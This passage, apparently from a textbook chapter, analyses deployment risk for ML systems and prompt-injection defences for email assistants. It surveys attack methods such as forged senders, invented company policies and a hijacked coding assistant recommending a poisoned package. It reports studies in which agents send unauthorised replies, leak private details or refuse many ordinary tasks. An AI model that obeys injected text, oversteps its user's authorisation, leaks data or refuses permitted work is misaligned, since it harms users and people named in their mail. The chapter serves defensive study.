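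How well a classifier works also depends on who moves first. Gilmer and colleagues explain that if attackers stick to one method, the defender can collect samples and train a classifier to recognise them. If attackers can study the classifier before choosing a method, there is no fixed pattern to learn. Spam filtering falls between these cases, since spammers adapt but the filter's operators can retrain it every day.

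Other defences assume that some hostile text will reach the model, and limit what that text can do. One design isolates untrusted data by using two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a plan. The second has no tools, reads mail from strangers, and may return only simple values, such as a date or a sum of money. If the user asks for an invoice's due date to go in the calendar, a hostile invoice can supply a false date but cannot make the assistant send an email. This works only for tasks that can be planned before reading the message, so an employee can't ask the assistant to do whatever a colleague's email requests. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) describes a broader move in this direction, in which developers specify the steps an agent may take and leave only local decisions to the model.

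Narrow permissions limit the harm whatever the model does, as long as ordinary software enforces them. An injection may override a sentence in the model's instructions telling it not to contact outsiders. Narrow permissions also make the assistant less useful, and they still leave a risk of harm within what they allow. For example, a rule that the assistant may write only to people already in a conversation does not protect against a stranger who started the conversation. Software can check an address against a list, but whether a particular letter should go to that address depends on norms that are not in the list.

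Human confirmation requires a person to approve an action before the system takes it. It assumes that the screen shows what matters and that the person reads it. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, describes in *AI risk and resilience* (2026) how an attacker hijacked a developer's session with a trusted AI coding assistant, which then recommended a software package that the attacker had poisoned. Accepting the recommendation let the attacker steal credentials and spread a self-copying program through about 100 of the company's code repositories. Mandiant recommends checking packages automatically against an approved list and keeping passwords and keys where the assistant's extensions cannot read them, neither of which relies on developers being more suspicious.

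Monitoring means recording what a system does and looking for signs of attack. It can shorten an attack and reveal how it happened, provided the logs include the relevant actions and someone responds in time. It takes staff time, and the logs may contain private mail that another attacker could steal. Monitoring suits harms that build up slowly or that someone can undo. An alert that arrives an hour after an assistant deletes calendar entries is still useful, but it can't keep a medical letter private once the assistant has sent it to a stranger.

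### Five questions about a deployment

A deployment context consists of the facts of use that set the risk. Five questions cover most of them:

1. Who can supply inputs?
2. What can the system do?
3. Who is harmed if it goes wrong?
4. Can anyone undo the harm?
5. What else would catch the error?

The answers for the three running examples differ a great deal.

| | Spam filter | Hospital triage system | Email assistant |
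|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Anyone who knows an address | Mainly hospital staff and scanners | Anyone who knows an address, and authors of any document it reads |
| Actions | Delivers a message or moves it to junk | Changes the order in which a radiologist sees scans | Reads, drafts and sends mail |
| Who is harmed | The recipient, or the sender of a lost message | The patient | The user, the employer and people mentioned in the mail |
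| Reversibility | Usually good, since the recipient can delete spam or search the junk folder | Poor if treatment comes too late | Poor once a message has left |
| Other checks | The reader, and often a bank's fraud controls | The radiologist, perhaps hours later | Few, unless the employer adds them |

Evasion can affect both the spam filter and the triage system. Spammers can send the filter as many variations as they like, so its operators should expect to miss some and invest in quick retraining. A certified radius would be of little use for the filter because spammers write each message from scratch. Few outsiders can submit a scan to the hospital, so controlling who may upload one is likely to help more than making the model harder to fool.

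The hospital's most useful defence may be a rule that has nothing to do with machine learning, such as requiring a radiologist to look at every emergency scan within an hour, however the model ranks it. The rule limits the delay whether the cause is a doctored scan, a new scanner or an ordinary mistake by the model, so the hospital does not have to know which of these has happened. It takes up radiologists' time, and an hour is still too long for some patients. But the hospital can check that staff are following the rule much more easily than it can check that the model resists attacks that nobody has tried.

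Several of the answers are bad for the email assistant, because strangers can supply text, the system can act on it, and the harm may be permanent. If the employer lets the assistant write drafts but not send mail, the second and fourth answers improve without any change to the model. Narrow permissions and confirmation are therefore more valuable here than on a spam filter, which has almost no permissions to remove.

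Breier, Baldwin and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, build this kind of judgement into a scoring system. An organisation first rates how important a task is and how valuable the assets at risk are. These ratings determine the weights of its controls on data, models and security, and the weighted scores show how well it protects confidentiality, integrity and availability. A hospital could weight integrity heavily for a triage system and confidentiality heavily for its mail. Because the weighted scores are added together, a strong control can raise the total enough to hide a missing one. Excellent record-keeping, for example, could mask the fact that an assistant can send anything to anyone. A manager should therefore look at the individual scores too, as Breier and colleagues intend when they use the framework to find weak links.

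They also complain that people in machine learning think lowering risk means almost exclusively building more robust models. An organisation can also avoid a risk by not using the system for a task, transfer it, for example through insurance, or knowingly accept it. The five questions also help with that choice. Accepting the risk is reasonable when the harm is spam that a recipient can delete, but much harder to defend when it is a delay that could kill a patient who was never asked to accept it.

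Other checks may add little protection, because several defences can share a weakness. Two defences that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same attacks. Two classifiers trained on the same examples are probably closer to the second case. A classifier and a limit on permissions are a better pair, because wording that fools the classifier doesn't change the limit. Chu recommends combinations of defences for seven common kinds of attack on agents, and describes the risk that remains after each.

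*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes the layered spam defences at Facebook. The early layers stop large-scale attacks, such as an account that makes huge numbers of attempts to see what gets through. All the layers mix machine learning with other techniques. Deep learning, the technique behind most modern image and language models, works best at the bottom, which few events reach. The final decision draws on all the layers and is not immediate, so an attacker has to get past every layer with little feedback about which one stopped the last attempt.

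### When a check is worth its cost

A deployer can estimate whether a defence is worth paying for. Let N be the number of attacks in a year, L the loss from each success, p₀ the chance that an attack succeeds without the defence, and p₁ the chance that it succeeds with it. If the defence costs C a year, it pays when

N × (p₀ − p₁) × L > C

In an invented example, an email assistant receives 20 hostile messages a year, each with a 1% chance of success, and a successful attack costs €500,000. The expected loss is 20 × 0.01 × €500,000, or €100,000 a year. The employer then requires users to confirm each outgoing message, which cuts the chance of success to 0.1% and the expected loss to €10,000. If employees send 20,000 messages a year and spend 10 seconds confirming each one, they spend about 56 hours. At €40 an hour, the employer pays about €2,200 a year to reduce its expected loss by €90,000.

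The decision would be the same even if these figures were very inaccurate. The check would cover its cost even if employees stopped only 1 in 45 of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, so it could be worthwhile in an office where people usually click without reading. It would also cover its cost if each successful attack caused a loss of €13,000 instead of €500,000.

Now suppose that someone spends 10 seconds checking each of 20,000 messages that the company's spam filter has let through. The cost is again about €2,200. If 200 of the messages are spam, each would waste €2 of staff time, and a check that catches 90% of them saves €360. The company would therefore lose about €1,800 a year on the check. It would break even only if more than 1,200 of the 20,000 messages were spam, and in that case the company should probably replace the filter instead.

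But this result holds only if the average loss really is €2. If 1 missed message in 1,000 leads to a fraud costing €50,000, the average rises to about €52, and the check saves money. Even then, requiring a second person to approve large payments would probably cost less than having someone read all the mail.

Among other things, the calculation leaves out how much losses vary from year to year. The expected loss is €100,000, but with 20 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the company has an 82% chance of losing nothing and an 18% chance of losing at least €500,000. Confirmation lowers the 18% to about 2%, which may matter more to a small company than the average loss does.

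It also assumes that attackers don't respond to the defence. The 0.1% figure comes from attacks designed for an assistant without confirmation. Once attackers know that a person will look at the message, they may write injections that produce routine-looking mail. If the chance of success then rises to 0.5%, the remaining expected loss is €50,000 a year. Confirmation is still worth having, but an employer that agreed to bear €10,000 a year now bears five times as much.

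The defence's failures may also be correlated. If the 20 hostile messages are copies of one message, the defence might stop all of them in most years and miss nearly all of them in a bad one. The yearly average can stay the same while the worst year becomes too damaging for the company to survive.

Some harms also have no price. The €500,000 might include the employer's legal fees, fines and lost business, but it leaves out the harm to the customer whose medical letter went to a stranger. The hospital has a harder problem, because it would have to put a figure on a death to use the formula at all. It could instead limit how long any patient may wait and look for the cheapest way to stay within that limit. This avoids pricing a life in the calculation, though the choice of limit still reflects a judgement about how much safety is worth.

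### What real attackers do

Much of the research on adversarial machine learning is little help in making an estimate like the 20 hostile messages a year. Gilmer and colleagues found that well over 50 papers on defences used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input, usually an image, and may change it only slightly. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) says it remains unclear how this standard threat model applies to vision systems in use, or to models in other fields.

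Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make an undetectable change to an input they had not chosen, and could not find a compelling example. Attackers usually have more freedom, and a defence against tiny changes does little to stop those who do. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a copyright detector, but the viewers want the stream to succeed and will put up with a badly cropped picture. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can write it any way that works. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of its face-recognition camera.

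Gilmer and colleagues' best-known example is the stop sign. Many papers warn that an attacker could make small changes to a sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. This takes skill and might not work on the car's actual system, whereas knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car has to handle missing signs anyway. The researchers doubt that anyone should want a sign detector that resists subtle tampering if it is worse at recognising ordinary signs.

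A defence can be worth having even if it is imperfect. Companies often use statistical malware detectors while assuming that a determined attacker could fool them. Such a detector can still catch known families of malware from unsophisticated attackers, or send suspicious files to the right expert. It is useful for these limited tasks, but would be dangerous as the only protection for a power station.

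Four years later, Apruzzese and colleagues argued from industry evidence that attackers use simple tactics. The standard research attacks instead use a model's gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of an input would alter the output, to find the most damaging change. The team searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients or the kind of deliberately crafted inputs that researchers study. They also found that most of the phishing pages that had left a security company's detector uncertain were unlike anything in its training data.

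They argue that an attacker will choose the way to reach a goal that takes the least money and effort, so a defender with a limited budget should start with the attacks that take the least of both. Research tends to measure this by the number of queries an attacker makes to the model, which leaves out the attacker's time and skill. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal who values speed might prefer the third-placed team's method. The same researchers found that only 3 of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences gave a cost in money, and none of those 3 counted human effort.

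The setting also determines whether an attack is feasible. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders usually cannot see the model's gradients or send it queries, and its input measurements are so closely related that changing one tends to disturb others. The paper concludes that most defences against gradient attacks require substantial resources there and bring little benefit. The same defences might be more useful for an image filter that anyone can download and study.

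Research on AI agents may be repeating the pattern. Researchers can describe an attacker clearly without showing that such an attacker exists. Hossain and colleagues gave the 85 papers in their review an average of 4.1 out of 5 for the clarity of the threat model, but only 2.9 for how well the work applied to the real world.

There are two good objections to relying on what attackers have done so far. Successful evasion may leave no trace, so an incident database will tend to miss the best attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients. Worst-case research is also useful regardless of what attackers do now, because if a defence withstands someone who knows everything about it, the deployer does not have to worry about who learns what later. But few defences do, and those with proofs cover narrow threats.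 Most deployers must therefore choose between imperfect defences, and evidence about attackers is a better guide to that choice than a worst case that none of those defences can meet.

### When the context changes after release

A more serious objection is that a realistic threat model goes out of date. The employer may connect the assistant to its payment system, or let it read shared documents as well as mail. Each change alters an answer to one of the five questions, sometimes without anyone in security knowing. Given the argument from cost, we should expect attackers to change too. If an attack has a 1% chance of earning €1,000, each attempt is worth €10 on average. An attacker will not attack if an attempt costs €20, but will make as many attempts as possible if it costs €1. The number of attacks can therefore jump when the cost of an attempt falls below its expected return. If the 20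 hostile messages became 200, the expected loss in the earlier example would be €1 million without confirmation and €100,000 with it.

Google researchers looked for prompt injections on the web in early 2026 using Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, or attempts to keep AI systems away from a site. A few aimed to steal data or delete files, and these were generally crude. But the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

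The rise covers only three months and is reported as a percentage without a count, so it may involve only a small number of pages. The archive also leaves out most social media, and the search would have missed unusual wording. More importantly for the email assistant, an injection in a private message would never appear in a web archive. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, because more capable assistants are more valuable targets and attackers can now automate much of their work.

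Evidence from 2026 suggests that this has begun. In July, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reported that the security company Proofpoint had seen criminals developing injection tools and advertising them by subscription on closed forums. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) covered the same trend in August. Offering a tool for sale shows that the seller expects customers, though not that the tool works. But buyers need only the skill to carry out an attack, not the skill to design one, which is how many other kinds of cybercrime became common.

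Mandiant's evidence is stronger because it comes from investigating actual break-ins. In March 2026 Mandiant responded to numerous incidents linked to a group called TeamPCP, which used prompt injection to manipulate AI coding assistants and security scanners built on language models. An input classifier that uses a language model can be manipulated in the same way by the text it checks, so adding one may give attackers another target. These cases show that criminals now use prompt injection in real operations, but not how often, since Mandiant mostly sees organisations that already suspect a break-in.

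Attackers have also gained new abilities. In May, the Google Threat Intelligence Group's (GTIG) *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift towards industrial-scale use of generative models in attacks. Mandiant's report adds that GTIG had disclosed the first publicly confirmed case of a criminal planning mass attacks with an exploit that AI had helped to develop for a previously unknown software flaw. By November, GTIG was describing attackers who deploy teams of autonomous agents. According to SecurityWeek, the overall effect of this automation is greater speed. A defender who counted on a few days between the discovery of a flaw and its widespread exploitation may no longer have them.

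This is consistent with the argument of Apruzzese and colleagues, who expected attackers to prefer simple tactics. Prompt injection is such a tactic, since it needs only text and no gradients. But simple tactics can now achieve more. A crude injection that once made a chatbot say something silly may now reach an agent with access to a company's code. An employer that decided in 2023 that injection was mainly a laboratory problem may well have been right then, but would be wrong to rely on that decision today.

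How far ahead a deployer should look depends on how quickly it can change its defences. The employer can withdraw the assistant's permission to send mail in an afternoon, so it can plan around current attackers, as long as it watches for new ones and reassesses the risks whenever someone adds a tool or a source of text. A hospital can't do that if its triage model is built into scanners that the manufacturer updates once a year. It needs protection against attackers who may not exist yet, and this is a further reason to prefer a limit on waiting times to a defence designed around a particular attack.

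## How social norms decide what counts as an attack

Software can enforce a rule about who may receive an email assistant's messages, but someone first has to decide what the rule should be. An assistant does its job when it sends a customer's medical letter to the customer's new doctor, but sending the same letter to a stranger is a breach, even if the two messages are identical except for the address. The difference comes from a shared expectation about where medical information should go.

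### Privacy as appropriate flow

Contextual integrity is a theory about such expectations. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, used it to explain why surveillance can violate people's privacy even in public places. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information and rejects the simpler view that privacy is secrecy, which implies that every disclosure reduces it. On Nissenbaum's definition, a patient who describes her symptoms to a doctor gives up no privacy.

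Five parameters describe a flow. In a family doctor's referral letter, they are:

- the sender, who is the doctor
- the receiver, who is a specialist
- the subject, who is the patient
- the information type, which is symptoms and test results
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information moves, which here is that the doctor shares it in confidence for the patient's treatment.

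Changing even one of them can make the flow inappropriate. In an example from *6.6.3 Privacy*, a section of the social research textbook Bit by Bit, many people would not mind their doctor sharing their records with another doctor but would object if the doctor sold them to a marketing company. The sale changes both the receiver and the transmission principle. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives a case where only the information type changes. A medical setting calls for details of a patient's physical condition, but not of their salary.

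Nissenbaum prefers the word "norm" to "rule" because a norm can be implicit and emerge without anyone issuing it. Norms can also change for good reasons. When a hospital starts using a triage system, a software company may begin to receive scans that only hospital staff used to see. Sharing the scans breaks an old norm, which counts against the practice at first. The hospital can still justify it by its effects on the people involved, by wider ethical and political values, and by the purposes of healthcare, for example if patients with emergencies get treatment sooner.

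### From information to actions

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, think it is inadequate to describe prompt injection as instructions hidden in data, as security researchers often do. They imagine an AI assistant receiving an email that requests a travel refund and claims the department head has approved it. That claim is not an instruction. If it is true, the assistant should process the refund, and if it is false, someone may be committing fraud. A defence that makes the assistant ignore the email's contents will stop the fraud, but also genuine refunds.

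They therefore extend contextual integrity to actions. They treat an action as a flow from whoever requested it, through the agent, to whoever it affects, and describe it with the same five parameters.

| Parameter | Question about the action | In the refund request |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who really made the request? | The employee, or someone posing as the employee |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The owner of the bank account |
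| Subject | Whose data or interests does it affect? | The employer, who pays |
| Information type | What does the request call for? | A payment |
| Transmission principle | Who authorised it, and within what limits? | The department head, if the approval is real |

Many known attacks supply a false value for one of these parameters. An attacker can falsify the sender by disguising text as a message from the system's developer, or falsify the transmission principle by inventing a company policy. An attacker can also leave the parameters unchanged and try to persuade the agent that the action is legitimate, for example by claiming that an important client will leave unless someone confirms a meeting.

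On this account, a prompt injection is an attempt to make an agent breach the norms that apply to its task, so the same sentence can be an attack in one inbox and a routine notice in another. This definition is broader than the usual one and includes frauds that would also fool a human clerk. It covers two weaknesses, since a model may treat a stranger's text as a command or treat a stranger's false statement as true. Perfectly separating instructions from data would fix the first weakness but not the second.

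### Emails that differ in one clause

To test current defences, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used a language model to generate 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause. In one version, the clause claimed an authority the user had not given, such as a company policy allowing the assistant to send acknowledgements. In the other, the clause was neutral, such as a remark that an automated reply would be fine.

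They first ran all 8,400 emails through two versions of Prompt Guard, a classifier from Meta that detects injections. They measured each version's performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen email with a false claim a higher score than a randomly chosen neutral one. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The first version scored 0.43 and the second scored 0.59.

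This poor result is not surprising, because the researchers deliberately kept the usual vocabulary of injections out of the emails. Someone could probably train a classifier to spot claims of authority, but it would flag true claims as well as false ones, because an email alone cannot show whether the user authorised a reply.

The researchers then gave the emails to an assistant that could send mail. In some tests the user asked only for a summary, so the assistant should never have replied. In others the user asked for replies. The researchers compared Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with SecAlign 70B, a version trained further to resist prompt injection. The table shows how often each model sent a reply.

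| | Summary only, neutral email | Summary only, false claim | Replies requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97–98% |
| SecAlign 70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | Over 99% |
| Correct behaviour | 0% | 0% | About 100% |

SecAlign sent unauthorised replies much more often than Llama, the model it came from. Including a false claim in the email raised this rate by only about 4 percentage points for Llama and 3 for SecAlign. Both models mostly failed by going beyond what the user had asked for, whether or not the email contained a false claim.

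The set-up probably raised these rates, because the assistant had standing instructions to send mail directly when appropriate, without writing a draft or asking the user. A comparison of two related models also cannot show that training against injection generally makes agents overstep. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign's training may have covered only recognisable injection patterns, or assumed a simpler setting in which outside text never justifies an action.

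They also tested both models on 4,300 injections that people had written for a public contest, and asked each model for a summary with a warning about anything suspicious. Neither model sent any mail. Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and missed about 440, while SecAlign flagged 54.6% and missed about 1,950. An employer that relies on such warnings to notice an attack would be worse off with SecAlign, unless Llama also raises many more false alarms.

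In further tests, attacks tailored to the assistant's context almost always got it to send unauthorised mail.

### Why no fixed rule can be perfect

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that this problem has no complete solution. Their informal argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. For any action that a rule blocks, an attacker can describe circumstances that would make it legitimate.
2. The agent cannot verify whether those circumstances are real.
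3. So a fixed rule will either let some attacks through or block some legitimate requests.

An appendix proves a narrower version. Take two situations that look exactly the same to the agent, one in which an action is appropriate and one in which an attacker has faked the circumstances. Since the agent has the same information in both, it must act with the same probability p in both. Then

P(acts in the fake situation) + P(refuses in the genuine one) = p + (1 − p) = 1

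and at least one of the two errors has a probability of a half or more. An agent that acts 1% of the time will stop 99% of these attacks, but it will also refuse 99% of the genuine requests that look like them.

An attacker can invent a legitimate context for most of what an email assistant does. Even forwarding a whole mailbox to an outside address is legitimate if the address belongs to the company's lawyers. But an organisation can prevent this for a particular action by settling the norm in advance. If a hospital decides that only staff may send out test results, no story in an email can make it appropriate for an assistant to send them. This rule takes up staff time, and patients may wait longer.

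The premise that the agent cannot check the claim is weaker. An assistant that receives the refund request could ignore the email's claim and look for the approval in the company's expense system, where only the department head can enter one. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general method, in which a user gives an agent a digitally signed credential stating whom it acts for and what it may do. In the paper's example, a hospital's agent submits treatment details to an insurer's agent. If each can verify the other's credential, an outsider cannot simply pose as the hospital and file false claims.

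A credential proves who granted an authority and how far it extends, but not that the treatment took place or that the person who granted it had not been deceived. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that a trusted check removes the ambiguity where such a check exists, and that their theorem does not establish that lookalike situations exist in every deployment. They reply that each check covers only some claims, while attackers can keep inventing new claims. For example, an expense system can confirm an approval, but probably no database records whether a client is about to leave.

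The approval also has to specify what may be sent. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) analyses an assistant that must get its user's approval before sending a reply. If the approval permits the next message whatever it contains, an injection can use it to send the user's private data instead of the approved reply. If the approval covers the exact message, the injection can send only what the user approved. An attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the private data matches the approved reply.

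Dongol also gives a computer-checked proof that some injected leaks are impossible under certain conditions. The agent must follow a plan made before it reads any untrusted text. When it first reads such text, ordinary software must permanently withdraw every tool that an injection could use. If each injection can trigger only one tool call, an injection cannot reveal anything through the content or order of the agent's messages that the plan would not have revealed anyway. However, an agent that has lost permission to send mail cannot answer the message it has just read. The proof is therefore compatible with the impossibility argument, because the restrictions that prevent attacks also block some legitimate requests.

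The proof also assumes that whatever the plan allows is appropriate. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker who gets the calendar by injection learns only what they could have learned by asking for a meeting, so the assistant counts as secure. The proof does not address whether Alice should share her calendar so freely, which is a question about norms.

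The conclusion rules out perfection but not a low rate of failure, because the theorem applies only to requests the agent cannot tell apart and does not show how common these are. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests to send a medical letter to a new address is fraudulent, each wrongful disclosure costs €50,000, and each wrongly refused request costs €5. Sending every letter costs an average of €50 per request, while refusing every request costs about €5. If the agent checks each request with a €3 phone call to the number on file, and this catches 99% of the frauds, the average falls to €3.50.

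Clearer instructions can also reduce errors. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested three models on 100 email threads that each contained two requests. The user had authorised one, such as creating a support ticket, but not the other, such as confirming a commitment to an outside supplier. The models wrote to the outsider in 65%, 34% and 6% of the threads. After the user added that outside messages needed sign-off, the rates fell to 12%, 0% and 0%. A result of 0 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The test also did not include any attacks on the models.

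*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) gives a different impossibility result, for wrappers that rewrite prompts before they reach a model. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and treats similar prompts similarly, and small changes can gradually turn a safe prompt into an unsafe one, then the wrapper cannot make every output safe, because at least one prompt exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe must pass through unaltered. The result does not apply to systems that can reject prompts outright, so here too a defender can avoid this limit by refusing some legitimate requests.

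Tests of actual defences have found the same trade-off. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 78 papers and found that the usual benchmarks mostly use tasks fully specified by the user's request. A defence can do well on these by making the agent ignore everything else it reads. They built a benchmark in which agents had to rely on information they found during the task, for example by following a configuration file, and tested eight defences. None combined high trustworthiness, high usefulness and low delay.

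### A separate policy for each task

One way to improve the trade-off is to replace a single fixed rule with a new set of rules for each task. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, built a prototype called Conseca that does this in three steps:

1. The developer decides what information to trust. In the prototype this includes the user's request, email addresses and file names, but not the contents of emails.
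2. A language model reads only the trusted information and the documentation for the agent's tools. It then writes a policy for the task, with a reason for each rule.
3. Ordinary software compares every action that the agent proposes with the policy, and blocks any action that the policy does not allow.

A hostile email cannot alter the policy, because the model that writes the policy never reads the email. In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy forbids the agent from deleting anything and lets it send mail only from Alice's account, to work addresses, with "urgent" in the subject line. These rules are easy to enforce, but they only approximate the norm. They do not restrict the body of the message, so the agent could still send one colleague's salary to another.

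Tsai and Bagdasarian tried the prototype on 20 office tasks, such as backing up important files by email. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.2 under a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed none under a fixed policy that banned all changes, because every task required some change.

They also planted an email from an employee asking for all messages about urgent security flaws. The unprotected agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. That instruction effectively gave authority to anyone who wrote such an email, and Conseca could not determine whether this employee should have it.

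The test was small, with tasks the researchers wrote themselves and a single planted email. It suggests that policies for individual tasks can block some inappropriate actions while reducing usefulness about as much as a loose fixed rule does. Tsai and Bagdasarian describe two fundamental limits. The policy can only be as good as the model is at identifying the user's preferences, social norms and the steps the task requires. And because the model receives only trusted information, it cannot anticipate actions that depend on untrusted content, such as the jobs listed in a manager's email.

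Several parties decide which norms Conseca enforces. The developer chooses what to trust and writes the example policies that the model imitates. The language model stands in for an expert who knows the user's norms, so its training also shapes the rules. Users can approve a policy before the task begins only if the developer gives them the chance. The people whose information is in the mail have no formal role.

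In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) propose a design that would give the employer more of this power. The employer would write policies centrally, and software outside the agent would check each outgoing message against norms about its sender, recipient, task and type of data. The check could let medical information reach a health application but not a restaurant-booking service. They acknowledge that an attacker might manipulate the context the agent passes to the checking software, and leave open how to define the policies.

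### Oversharing without an attacker

An agent can also breach a norm without anyone trying to make it do so. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on AgentCIBench, a set of 117 everyday office and household tasks. Each task required the agent to share some information with a particular person and leave out other information that was just as easy to find. For example, an agent might have to send a colleague a list of office supplies from a shopping list that also contained personal items.

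Twelve of the 15 agents leaked information in more than half of the tasks, and the average leakage rate was 67.9%. An agent could do the tasks well and still leak. Gemini 3.1 Pro shared the required information in 96.6% of tasks and leaked in 98.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 shared it in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8%, but it refused 41.9% of the tasks.

These rates are better for comparing agents with each other than for estimating how often agents leak in ordinary use, because the researchers used an automated search to find tasks in which other agents had leaked. The leaks are not attacks, since nobody intended them, and a defence that only checks for hostile text will miss them.

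Goel and Gurevych tried three short additions to the instructions of three agents. One addition asked the agent to name the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing. Among tasks the agents did not refuse, leakage fell from an average of 51.7% to between 16% and 19%, and the agents included the required information more often. Some trade-off between security and usefulness may be unavoidable, but these agents could still improve on both.

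A separate filter that removed private details from finished messages did much worse. It cut leakage to 10.2% of all tasks, but the share of messages with all the required information dropped from 63.3% to 22.5%. The filter had no information about the task, so it often removed details that the recipient needed.

### Are there settled norms for agents?

All of this assumes that agents have norms to follow. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026) reports that thirty experts who met in Valencia in March 2026 disagreed about this. Some thought researchers should discard contextual integrity and develop new concepts, because agents do not yet operate in a setting with well-defined norms. Others thought its central idea was still sound but had to be applied differently, since an agent may turn one instruction into actions across many services, each with its own norms.

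Each side is right about different norms. Many norms that already exist in a setting can also apply to agents. For example, a hospital does wrong if it sends a patient's test results to a stranger, whether a clerk or an agent sends them. Norms specific to agents are less settled. People may disagree about whether an assistant should be allowed to reply in its user's name without disclosing that it wrote the reply, or to plan a meeting today using something it read in a private message last month.

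*The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (Diamantis, 2025) describes and criticises the procedure that contextual integrity offers for evaluating new practices. The first step is to find an older setting that resembles the new one and compare their information flows. For instance, scholars once compared internet search engines to public libraries. If the new flow departs from the old norms, the second step is to ask whether it serves general moral and political values or the purposes of the setting well enough to be acceptable.

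What the email assistant should be allowed to read depends largely on what it is compared to. If it is like a secretary, it may read everything in the inbox and use its discretion, but if it is like an outside contractor, it should perhaps see only the messages its task requires. Diamantis argues against making contextual integrity a legal standard because this kind of flexibility would favour companies in court. Diamantis predicts that judges would be swayed by the better arguments companies can pay for, both about which comparison fits and about what purposes a new practice serves. A similar worry arises outside court, because the company that designs an assistant also chooses its default settings, which users may come to regard as normal.

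Norms can also develop through use. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian simulated 300 conversations in which a user allowed an agent to handle certain requests from another person, who later asked for something the permission didn't cover. Three models carried out 30% to 36% of these improper requests when there was no history of routine ones. With that history, the rate fell to 7% for one model and about 24% for the other two. But an attacker who takes part in the early exchanges can influence what the agent comes to treat as normal.

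### When norms differ

Even long-established norms vary between places, and people argue about their purposes. Nissenbaum notes that people who agree on the general aims of healthcare still disagree about whether doctors should follow patients' wishes or steer them. Jenkins and colleagues add that standards of fairness and acceptable risk differ across legal systems, cultures and institutions, so an agent's designers should make clear whose standard it applies and how people can challenge it. The impossibility theorem cannot resolve these disagreements, because it assumes a norm has already been chosen.

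Benchmark designers also have to choose which norms to apply. In one AgentCIBench test, a user who was going out asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check the to-do list and message Nora what remained. The agent sent all 12 items, and the benchmark counted four as leaks, including ones about the vet and the dry-cleaner. Some users would be embarrassed by this message, while others would say the agent did exactly what they asked. Goel and Gurevych acknowledge that such judgements may vary with culture, organisation and personal preference, and advise developers to adapt the norms to their system's users.

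The choice of norm also affects how difficult an attack is. Suppose one hospital normally discusses test results with a patient's close family, while another requires the patient's written consent. A woman emails each hospital's assistant to ask about her mother's results. At the first hospital, an impostor only has to pass as the daughter. At the second, an impostor must also fake the consent, but a real daughter whose mother is too ill to sign may get no answer. No single default suits both hospitals, so a company that sells them the same assistant can let each set its own rule. If a hospital doesn't set one, the company's default applies.

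## Whose security is protected

The companies that build and deploy an ML system usually choose the norms it follows. Its defences then work against everyone who departs from those norms, including people with good reasons to. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, drew a political argument from this, using face recognition as their main case:

1. Security specialists call anyone who interferes with a system an attacker.
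2. Some of the people who interfere are protesters, researchers or people the system judges.
3. Hardening a system, which means making it more resistant to attack, works against these people too.
4. So the choice to harden a system is political.

### The argument step by step

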